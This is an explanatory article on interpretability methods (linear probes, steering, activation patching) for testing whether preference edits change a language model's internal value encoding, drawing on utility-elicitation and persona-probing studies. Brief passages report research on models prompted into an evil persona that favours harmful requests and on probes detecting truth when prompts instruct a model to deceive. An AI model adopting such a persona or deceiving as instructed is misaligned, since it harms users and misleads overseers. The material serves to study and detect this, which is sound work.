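# Comparing a language model's internal value representations before and after its preferences are changed

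## How a change of preference can be built into a model

A language model that is offered many pairs of tasks, and told to do whichever it would rather do in each pair, picks some tasks far more often than others. Developers can change which tasks it picks by training it further or by adding an instruction to its prompt. Comparing its choices before and after can show that it used to pick X and now picks Y, but not how the change came about. The model may now rate X lower than before, or it may rate X just as highly and convert that rating into a different choice.

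A *preference intervention*, or preference edit, is any change meant to alter what a model chooses. The *original model* and the *edited model* are the same model before and after the edit. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have several ways of comparing them.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The word "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

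Each layer adds its result to the list it received instead of replacing it. This running total is usually called the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a shared communication channel in their survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The activation after layer 20 is the starting list plus everything the first 20 layers have added. Information from an early layer can therefore survive to the end, even if no later layer uses it.

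A model that chooses between two tasks could do so in stages. Some layers would work out how favourable each task is, and later layers would turn the comparison into the answer "A" or "B". The model's *value encoding* is the way its activations represent how favourable an option is to it. An edit might change the encoding or what the later layers do with it.

### How training changes what a model chooses

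In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with the replies they want and adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, to make those replies more probable. To make a model prefer Y, they could fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant chooses Y.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns from comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to replace a longer procedure, which first trains a separate network to score replies and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores. Each DPO example consists of a prompt, a preferred reply and a dispreferred reply. The method keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each reply it computes

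r = β × log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the reference),

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is −log σ(r for the preferred reply − r for the dispreferred reply). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios equal 1, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, then with β = 1 σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. Training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

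Rafailov and colleagues call r an implicit reward, and their paper's subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a reward model". Both descriptions are about the model's output probabilities. The formula contains no activations, so internal changes that produce the same probabilities lower the loss equally. The same holds for supervised fine-tuning. Training with either objective could therefore change how the model values the options, or only how it answers.

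Many experiments apply these methods through *low-rank adapters* (LoRA). This technique, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so a layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. Its *rank* is the number of independent directions it can use. *LoRA* reports that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose full matrices have a rank of up to 12,288. B starts at zero, so the edited model begins as an exact copy of the original, and subtracting BA after training restores the original. This helps with before-and-after comparisons because the researcher knows exactly which weights differ. However, knowing which weights differ does not show what the change does, because the effects of even a rank-one change in an early layer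 pass through every later layer.

### Two meanings of "preference"

Papers in this area use the word "preference" for two different things, and the difference decides what a measurement means.

In one sense, a preference is a model's own disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) measured such dispositions in 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Each model had to name one of two options and then carry it out, so its choice was a *revealed* preference. A *stated* preference is only the model's report of what it would choose. From many forced choices, researchers can fit a number to each option, called its *elicited utility*, with higher numbers for options that are chosen more often.

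In the other sense, a preference is a label recording that a judge of the model's replies, either a person or an AI system standing in for one, found one reply better than another. DPO trains a model on these labels. Reward models, the separate scoring networks that DPO makes unnecessary, are also trained on them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes reward models as proxies for human preferences that turn a text into a single number.

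Scores for people's judgements of replies and scores for models' choices of tasks are easy to confuse because both can use the Bradley–Terry model. It puts the probability that option 1 beats option 2 at exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the options' scores. Rafailov and colleagues use it for human judgements of replies, and Wang and colleagues use it for models' choices of tasks. The two kinds of score can differ. Wang and colleagues found that models chose the short version of a job over the long one more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Yet, as they point out, training often rewards models for doing tedious work.

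Researchers have trained probes, or internal detectors, for each sense. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had a model choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, then fitted a probe to predict each task's elicited utility from the activation at the end of its description. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) took pairs of finished replies from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated replies, and trained a probe to tell the chosen reply from the rejected one using the activation at each reply's last token.

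Gilg and colleagues' probe estimates how much the model favours doing a task, whereas Sinha and colleagues' probe estimates which reply the raters liked. A model could represent the raters' taste accurately without tending to follow it in its own choices. So if training made the raters' labels harder to read from the activations, that would not show that the model's own valuation of tasks had changed.

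### Probes, steering and patching

A *linear probe* makes a prediction from an activation by multiplying each number in it by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known answers and test them on held-out examples. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction rises as an activation moves along it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on the method, stresses that probes only measure a model, since fitting one leaves the model unchanged.

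A researcher can use a probe in two ways to compare an original model with an edited one. A *transferred probe* keeps the weights fitted on the original model and applies them to the edited model's activations. A *refitted probe* has new weights, fitted on the edited model's activations and new choices.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present but represented in different terms from the ones the probe tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for telling the current player's pieces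 from the opponent's reached 99 per cent, because the network represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

Three further techniques test use directly, by changing an activation and watching the output.

- *Deletion* removes the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction. If h is the activation and w the list of probe weights, the new activation is h − (h·w ÷ |w|²)w. If the model's behaviour changes, the deleted part mattered.
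- *Steering* adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations. Gilg and colleagues added their probe's direction to the tokens that describe one task and subtracted it from the tokens that describe the other, and the model's choices moved towards the boosted task. A random direction of the same size had no effect.
- *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of saving an activation while a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it at the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome to Paris, that activation carries the information that separates the two prompts. A researcher can also copy an activation from the original model into the edited one.

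The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it. They also warn about backup components, which do little until the component that normally does the job is disabled. In one study the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a component can have a large role even if deleting it changes little.

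Other methods, called *model diffing*, list the differences between models without requiring researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Their tools include sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a few active features, and crosscoders, which do the same for two models at once.

### Three accounts of an edit

If an edit makes a model pick Y where it used to pick X, there are three competing explanations of what changed inside the model.

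Under *output remapping*, the activations still encode the original valuation, X above Y, and the late layers still use it but turn it into an answer differently.

In a *changed value encoding on the same axis*, the late layers work as before and the model still represents favourability along the same direction, but X is now lower along that direction, or Y is higher.

In a *switch to a different axis*, the late layers stop using the old direction and base the answer on another one. The model may still represent the old valuation, but that representation no longer affects the choice.

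An example with two numbers shows how the accounts differ. Take a model whose activation for option X is (2, 1) and for option Y is (1, 3), and which picks the option with the larger first number. It picks X. A researcher has fitted a probe on many options in this original model, and the probe puts all its weight on the first number. Now consider three edits:

1. The final rule reverses, so the model picks the option with the smaller first number.
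2. X moves to (0, 1), and the rule stays the same.
3. The activations stay the same, and the model compares the second numbers.

All three make the model pick Y. Each amounts to a rank-one change in LoRA's terms, so the small size of an adapter does not favour one account over another. The tests give these results:

| | Edit 1: output remapping | Edit 2: changed encoding, same axis | Edit 3: different axis |
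|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of X and Y | (2, 1) and (1, 3) | (0, 1) and (1, 3) | (2, 1) and (1, 3) |
| Model's choice | Y | Y | Y |
| Refitted probe predicts | Y | Y | Y |
| Transferred probe predicts | X | Y | X |
| Choice after deleting the first number | tie | tie | Y |
| Choice after deleting the second number | Y | Y | tie |

The refitted probe succeeds after every edit, so its success doesn't distinguish between the edits. The model has the same activations and makes the same choice after Edit 1 as after Edit 3, so any fitting method receives the same data and returns the same probe. If there were many options whose first and second numbers varied independently, the refitted weights would begin to differ. The weight on the first number would be negative after Edit 1, and the weight on the second would be positive after Edit 3. But Gilg and colleagues found that several probes at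 right angles to one another could track a real model's preferences, so the weights of any one of them are weak evidence about which direction the model uses.

The transferred probe distinguishes Edit 2, the only edit after which the old axis still predicts the new choice. After the other two edits, the probe still predicts X. The old preference can still be read from the edited model, which is called *residual decodability*, but this decodability does not show whether the model still uses that preference. Deleting the first number tests whether it does. After Edit 1, the deletion makes the two options tie and the model chooses at random, because the reversed rule still depends on the old valuation. After Edit 3, the deletion changes nothing, but deleting the second number produces the tie.

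Steering along the old axis would distinguish the three edits. Raising an option's first number makes the original model more likely to pick that option. It has the opposite effect after Edit 1, the same effect after Edit 2, and no effect after Edit 3. Patching the original activation (2, 1) into the edited model in place of X's current one restores the old choice only after Edit 2, because only that edit changed the activation.

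The accounts also predict different behaviour on untested options. For example, the original model would rank a new option Z, with activation (3, 2), first. Z would come last after Edit 1, stay first after Edit 2, and come in the middle, behind Y, after Edit 3. A researcher who knew to test Z could tell the edits apart by asking the model to choose. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which options will reveal the difference, which is the practical reason for inspecting its internal representations.

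In a real network, whether a change appears to be in the encoding or the output can depend on which layer is probed. If training changes only layer 30, a probe at layer 20 will still detect the old valuation, which looks like output remapping, while a probe at layer 40 may detect a changed one. The best layer for reading a preference may also differ from the best one for controlling it. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues got their strongest steering effect at layer 23, but their probe generalised best at layer 32. A comparison at a single layer can therefore support the wrong account.

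The other complication is drift. Barez and colleagues note that a probe fitted at one stage of training works less well at another, because the model may have changed how its activations encode the same information. Suppose training swapped the two numbers in both the activations and the final rule. X would become (1, 2), Y would become (3, 1), and the model would compare second numbers and still pick X. The model's preferences have not changed, but the transferred probe now predicts Y, and the deletions give the same pattern as a switch to a different axis. Testing the probe on pairs where the model's choice did not change can reveal the swap. After Edits 1 and 3, the transferred probe still reproduces the original model's choices exactly, so it is wrong only on pairs where the choice changed. After a swap, it is also wrong on pairs where the choice stayed the same.

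## Rewriting a model's utilities to match a simulated citizens' assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) aimed to change a language model's values as well as its answers. They estimated utilities from the choices of 23 models and found that the activations of larger models encode those utilities. They then trained a small model to choose as a simulated assembly of US citizens would. They did not probe that model after training, so their results are compatible with all three accounts of an edit.

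### Asking a model what it prefers

The experiments used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt contained two of them as options A and B, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only the letter. The answers were stated preferences, because nothing happened as a result of them.

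Mazeika and colleagues asked the model to choose between each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. The order matters because models tend to give the same letter when they have no strong preference. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when offered $10,000 and the car in both when offered $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns a habit of answering "A" into an even split, which the researchers treat as indifference. Utilities fitted to the averaged answers also predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

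An edit could also change which answer position a model favors when in doubt. If training taught the model to answer "B" in those cases, a researcher who presented the options in only one order would mistake this habit for new preferences.

### From choices to utilities

To turn the choices into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a *Thurstonian* model. It treats an outcome's utility as a quantity that varies a little each time the model considers the outcome. For outcome x, the values follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μx and variance σx². The language model picks x over y whenever x's value comes out higher. If the two values vary independently, their difference is also Gaussian, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Therefore

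P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, so two outcomes with equal means split the choices evenly.

Suppose x has mean 1.0 and variance 0.36, and y has mean 0.5 and variance 0.64. The means differ by 0.5 and the variances add up to 1, so the model should pick x with probability Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, which is about 14 of 20 trials. If both variances were 2, the probability would fall to Φ(0.25), or about 0.60, which is about 12 of 20 trials.

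Fitting finds the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, which for 500 outcomes requires estimating 1,000 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. On randomly chosen held-out pairs, the fit predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random.

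The fitted utilities have no fixed scale or zero point. Adding 3 to every mean doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and neither does doubling every mean and every standard deviation σ. A drop in an outcome's mean from 1.0 to 0.5 after an edit therefore does not by itself show that the model values the outcome less. A before-and-after comparison has to use the order of the outcomes or the predicted probabilities.

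Beliefs also complicate the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to the news that it has. An edit could therefore lower an outcome's utility by changing the model's beliefs without changing its values.

Another question is whether a single ranking describes a model's preferences at all. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour, repeated the elicitation with 136 to 168 outcomes per subject area and checked whether saving more members of the same species, religion or country received a higher utility. The rank correlation between the number saved and the utility averaged 0.9998 and never fell below 0.9979. The fit clearly recovers this obvious order, but that is an easier test than comparing unlike outcomes, such as a kayak and a fall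 in poverty.

The Thurstonian model treats every inconsistency as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that assumption by estimating how much intransitivity noise alone could produce. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x should beat z by at least as wide a margin. Every model in the study broke this rule significantly more often than noise would explain, on every dataset. Mazeika and colleagues had found that preference cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Both results can be right, because a departure from a single ranking can be statistically significant but small. Still, it would be prudent to score any probe against the model's actual choices as well as the fitted utilities.

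A model's preferences can also vary with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how deployment context reshapes preferences, groups Mazeika and colleagues with researchers who look for one value system across a whole model. When Mazeika and colleagues translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options, or put long software logs before the questions, GPT-4o's utilities changed little. An edited model might be less stable, particularly if it was trained on only one wording.

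### Reading utilities from activations

Mazeika and colleagues next tested whether the utilities could be read from the models' activations. They passed each outcome description through a model on its own and fitted linear probes to predict the outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance from the activations. Putting the predicted values into the formula above gives a predicted choice for any pair of outcomes.

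For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model tested, even the probe on the best layer performed near chance. Accuracy rose with model size, and for Llama-3.3-70B it approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. Probe error also tended to be lower in deeper layers. Ren and colleagues (2026) later got a similar result across twelve open-weight models, according to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether language models have anything like good or bad feelings. Ren and colleagues' probes predicted 82.9 per cent of preferences, against 84.6 per cent for a fit to the choices. The utilities in that study described how good or bad an interaction was for the model.

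This kind of probe scores an outcome without information about the outcome it will be compared with. Its success in the 70B model therefore shows that the activations for a single description contain enough information to place that outcome in the model's ranking. As with any probe, this does not show whether the model uses the information when it chooses.

### Training on the assembly's votes

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, picked by lot, who deliberate on a public question. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model voted six times on each question, in the role of a different citizen each time. The citizens' ages, occupations, incomes, home states and other details came from US census survey data, and the researchers randomly made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican. The citizens did not talk to one another, so the procedure was closer to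 a small opinion poll.

The share of votes for option A became a target, p. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,196 questions about 373 outcomes with a loss that has two parts. The first is

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters. If four of the six citizens vote for A, p is about 0.67, and the loss is lowest when the model also gives A a probability of 0.67. The second part is a penalty on the squared distance between the activations of the original model and those of the model in training, added up over all layers. It applies only to a separate set of ordinary instructions and replies, to preserve the model's general abilities. The researchers also froze the final step, which converts the last activation into scores for tokens.

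These restrictions do not rule out any of the three accounts. Because the final step was frozen, training could not simply swap the scores of "A" and "B" there, but it could still change any of the earlier layers. The penalty keeps activations close to their original values on unrelated text, but it does not directly limit how they change when the model reads a preference question.

On 2,550 held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment, it rose from 41.7 to 79.6 per cent. That version used a larger set of questions, and ten citizens discussed each question over two turns before voting. The starting model was the same, so its initial agreement depended heavily on how the researchers simulated the citizens.

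The original model disagreed with the majority on 26.8 per cent of the test questions and the edited model on 9.4 per cent. Because each question had only two possible answers, the edit must have changed between 17.4 and 36.2 per cent of the model's choices. In the earlier version, the range was 37.9 to 78.7 per cent. The later experiment therefore left most of the model's choices unchanged, which affects how a probe should be scored.

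Mazeika and colleagues present the method as a way to "directly reshape the underlying preference structures" of a model, unlike training that modifies "surface behaviors". The three results they offer in support are all behavioural.

The first is accuracy on held-out questions. They split their data by question, and each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average, so the test questions were mostly new pairings of familiar outcomes. A model could do well on them by learning a score for each outcome in any layer.

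"Utility Engineering" also reports that the edit visibly reduced political bias in the model's utilities for US policy proposals. This is better evidence of generalisation, but the policy questions used the same forced-choice format as the training, so the reduction could have come from a change in how the late layers answer such questions.

The third result comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum to save from a fire. The model named its highest-utility option 36.6 per cent of the time before the edit and 30.0 per cent afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the edited model still uses its underlying utilities. The result would be informative if the edit had changed which painting ranked first, because an edit that affected only A-or-B answers would then leave the free-text answers following the old ranking, and the score should fall sharply. If the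 edit left the ranking of paintings alone, the score would hold up whether or not the edit affected free-text answers.

Neither the revised preprint nor the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 reports a probe of the edited model, in the main text or the appendices. A search found no follow-up study that reports one. The closest work is by Gilg and colleagues, who fitted a probe on one model and applied it unchanged to fine-tuned versions of that model, but their fine-tuning gave the model new characters and did not aim at a chosen set of utilities.

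### The missing test

The materials for the test already exist in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. A researcher could run it in five steps:

1. Elicit utilities from the original and the edited model, using the same outcomes, both orders and several wordings. The edited model's own choices define the new utilities. The assembly's votes are a poor substitute, since the edited model still departs from them on 9.4 per cent of questions.
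2. Keep some outcomes out of the fine-tuning, to see whether the edit extends to them, and keep some out of the probe fitting, to test the probes.
3. Save both models' activations for every outcome at every layer.
4. Fit the transferred probe on the original model's activations and the old utilities, and the refitted probe on the edited model's activations and the new utilities.
5. Apply each probe to the activations of both models, and score its predictions against the old utilities and against the new ones.

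This gives eight scores. The table shows what each account predicts for accurate probes, counting only the pairs where the two models choose differently.

| Probe | Activations from | Scored against | Output remapping | Changed encoding, same axis | Different axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | original model | old utilities | high | high | high |
| Transferred | original model | new utilities | low | low | low |
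| Transferred | edited model | old utilities | high | low | high |
| Transferred | edited model | new utilities | low | high | low |
| Refitted | original model | old utilities | low | high | low |
| Refitted | original model | new utilities | high | low | high |
| Refitted | edited model | old utilities | low | low | low |
| Refitted | edited model | new utilities | high | high | high |

The four scores for probes tested on the model they were fitted to are the same under every account, so they show only whether the probes work. The other four scores distinguish a changed encoding from the two alternatives. If the preferences changed along the same axis, the refitted probe will have learned roughly the same direction as the transferred one, so it will recover the old preferences from the original model's activations.

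Output remapping and a switch to a different axis look the same in the table, because both leave the activations at the probed layer unchanged. Telling them apart requires deletion or steering.

Output remapping would also have to be more complicated here than reversing the model's choices. The original model agreed with the assembly on 73.2 per cent of questions, so reversing every choice would have cut agreement to 26.8 per cent. The late layers would have to combine the old valuation with other information, for example by lowering the value of outcomes in which the model itself receives money. The refitted probe could still score well if the activations at its layer linearly encode that information.

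If the researcher counted all pairs, an unchanged encoding could be mistaken for a changed one. Suppose the edit changed 25 per cent of the choices and the transferred probe reproduced every old choice. The probe would match the new choices on 75 per cent of all pairs, which might look like evidence that it tracks the new values, but it would match none of the choices that changed.

Real probes make mistakes, especially on close calls, which are probably the easiest choices for an edit to change. The transferred probe's scores on the edited model should therefore be compared with its scores on the original model. If it matches 65 per cent of the old choices on the changed pairs when applied to the original model, a score of about 65 per cent on the edited model would indicate an unchanged encoding, and a score of about 35 per cent would indicate one that had fully followed the new choices.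 The unchanged pairs serve as the check for drift.

The refitted probe needs its own control. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that probes can extract information about human preferences from pretrained models before any preference training. A probe might therefore predict the assembly-like preferences from the original model's activations because the descriptions contain the relevant facts. To test this, the researcher can fit a third probe to the new utilities using the original model's activations. If it does as well as the refitted probe, the refitted probe's success is not evidence about the edit. Even if the edit did change the encoding, the refitted probe might predict the new choices from the original model by relying on facts that both models represent. For this reason, the transferred probe's scores on the edited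 model are more trustworthy evidence.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) illustrates the difficulty in another setting. It reports fine-tuning Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that handles images and text, to answer questions about diagrams. The answers improved, but new probes trained on the fine-tuned model were about as accurate as those trained on the original. Fine-tuning may have made existing information usable, but the paper also allows that it changed the representations in ways the probes could not detect.

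The text being probed also matters. Mazeika and colleagues probed outcome descriptions on their own but fine-tuned the model on questions with two options. Their penalty discouraged changes on ordinary text, which a description on its own may resemble more than it resembles a forced choice. The transferred probe could then recover the old valuation from these descriptions even if the model now computes a new one whenever it has to choose. Probing the same outcomes inside the questions would show whether this happens.

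Running the test at every layer would help to locate the change, but results from early layers need caution. In Gilg and colleagues' work, the probe's predictions already correlated with the utilities at about 0.6 at layer 2, but the probes' directions agreed with one another only from about layer 26 onwards. A transferred probe from an early layer may therefore test a direction that the later layers do not share.

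## One preference probe applied to prompted and fine-tuned personas

Gilg and colleagues ran part of the comparison that is missing from "Utility Engineering". They changed a model's preferences by giving it a *persona*, a character with its own tastes, and then tested a transferred probe on the new activations. They call the chatbot's default persona, a helpful assistant, the Assistant. The other personas came from prompting or further training.

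In the latest preprint by Gilg and colleagues, the probe followed prompted personas on one model and character-trained versions of another. It failed on a third model with a fine-tuned persona, where they call transfer "much weaker than prompt-induced". These results support a narrower claim than their abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, which describes the preference representation as "largely shared across personas".

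### Fitting the probe

The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from five public sources: real ChatGPT conversations, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. The model chose one task from each pair and had to complete it. The researchers then used a Thurstonian fit to turn the choices into utilities, as in "Utility Engineering".

The experiments used two models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports that utilities from three repeat measurements on Gemma correlated with the original ones at r = 0.94. An r of 1 means that two sets of numbers lie on a perfect rising line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means they lie on a perfect falling line.

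Like Mazeika and colleagues' probes, this one scores each option on its own. In Gemma, it uses the layer 32 activation at the token that closes the user's message. This activation contains 5,376 numbers, so the probe has more weights than there were training tasks (5,000). An ordinary linear fit could match all the training utilities and still fail on new tasks, so the researchers used *ridge regression*, a linear fit that penalizes large weights.

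They tested the probes on the remaining 1,000 tasks, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. The correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. They also grouped the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen, so the probes were not relying only on which topics each model prefers.

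### Two baselines

A probe could still do well by detecting what a task is about. If a model likes problems with a definite answer, for instance, a probe that detects such problems will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues tested how well a task's content alone predicts choices by fitting another linear probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a *text encoder*. A text encoder is a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations outperformed the encoder probe, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training.

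The choice of encoder matters a great deal. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* first used a much smaller one, which reached only 0.35 on left-out topics, against 0.82 for Gemma. After a reader objected that the comparison was unfair, the project switched to the larger encoder, which did almost as well as a probe on Gemma before its chatbot training (0.63). Much of the preference signal is therefore available from the text.

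The other baseline is the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the new persona's utilities. If the probe predicted the Assistant's preferences whichever persona was active, its predictions would correlate with the new persona's utilities about as strongly as the Assistant's utilities do. A correlation above this baseline suggests that the activations along the probe's direction have changed with the persona's preferences.

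A probe can beat this baseline by a small margin without tracking the persona at all. Errors in measuring the Assistant's utilities weaken their correlation with everything else, but a probe fitted on thousands of tasks averages out many of those errors. With a correlation of 0.94 between repeated measurements, a measured baseline of 0.70 would be about 0.72 without the noise, so a probe could gain about 0.02 from noise reduction alone. Removing noise cannot turn a negative correlation into a positive one, so personas with reversed preferences are the most informative cases.

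### Personas created by prompts

The mildest interventions were prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". These changed both how often the model picked tasks about cheese and the probe's scores for those tasks. Across the targeted tasks, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation stayed at 0.86 or higher when the researchers embedded the subject in another kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, where the model could like the subject but dislike the kind of task, or the reverse.

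In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to add a particular interest or an aversion to it. The task that matched the interest had the largest relative gain in probe score among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

For whole personas, the researchers tried 15 prompts on Gemma, measured the preferences each produced, and chose six that differed from one another. These were a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Only the evil persona's utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's (r = −0.146). The Assistant's probe still predicted the evil persona's utilities at r = 0.243.

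If the activations had still encoded only the Assistant's valuation, the probe should have scored about −0.13, the baseline correlation weakened by the probe's own errors. The positive result is therefore evidence against pure output remapping, at least at layer 32. But the correlation is weak, and the probe accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities (the correlation squared). The prompt seems to have changed the valuation partly along the old axis, and the other 94 per cent of the variation could reflect another axis, a non-linear encoding or noise.

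The result also held for probes fitted on personas other than the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe for each of the seven personas and applied it to the other six. All 42 combinations beat the utility-correlation baseline, with an average correlation of about 0.44. However, the predictions leaned towards the preferences of the persona used to fit the probe.

A probe's accuracy on its own persona poorly predicted how well it transferred to others. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own persona but transferred worst, while the contrarian's was the least accurate on its own persona and transferred best. Training one probe on several personas improved transfer. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on a left-out persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

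A more direct test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a benign request on the same topic. The researchers wrote a compliant opening for the model's reply to each request, then applied the probe to that reply. Harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower than their benign partners under the Assistant persona and 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. When the text encoder processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt, its gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

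This is evidence that the probe detects more than the content of the conversation. However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the prepared reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap narrowed but kept its sign. The encoder is not purely descriptive either, because its probe was trained on the same utilities. Its scores for true and false statements reversed when a prompt told the model to lie.

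### Why probes with different weights can agree

The usual measure of whether two probes' weights point in the same direction is their *cosine*, which is 1 for parallel lists of weights and 0 for lists at right angles. Among the seven probes, those for different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, and the highest was 0.31. The probes still transferred well, even though such low cosines look like strong evidence that each persona encodes its preferences differently.

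The cosine between two probes' weights treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, an activation might consist of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One probe, with weights (1, 1), adds the numbers, and another, with weights (1, −1), subtracts the second from the first. The weights are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But both predictions depend mostly on the first number, so they correlate at (100 − 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.98.

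A better measure takes this variation into account. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction, the *Mahalanobis cosine* of weights a and b is

aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between their predictions on a given set of activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure and the ordinary cosine on probes that separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one kind of statement to another, and the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lay in fewer than 100.

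A probe's weights also depend on the examples used to fit it. When Gilg and colleagues left out one of their five task sources and refitted the probe on the same model and persona, the new direction's cosine with the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared probe weights with the difference between the average activations of the two classes being separated. Refitting on different subsets of questions changed the weights noticeably but barely changed the difference in averages. The median cosine between the weights and the difference in averages was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

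The same problem can affect accuracy scores. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested whether probes could still recover the true answer when each of 14 system prompts told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive a rival. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes fitted separately for each prompt scored from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under a reference prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. The model's weights were identical throughout, so refitting created most of the apparent difference between prompts.

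A low cosine therefore does not show whether two personas use the same encoding. To find out, a researcher has to compare the probes' predictions on the same activations and test each probe on the other persona's utilities.

### Characters trained into the weights

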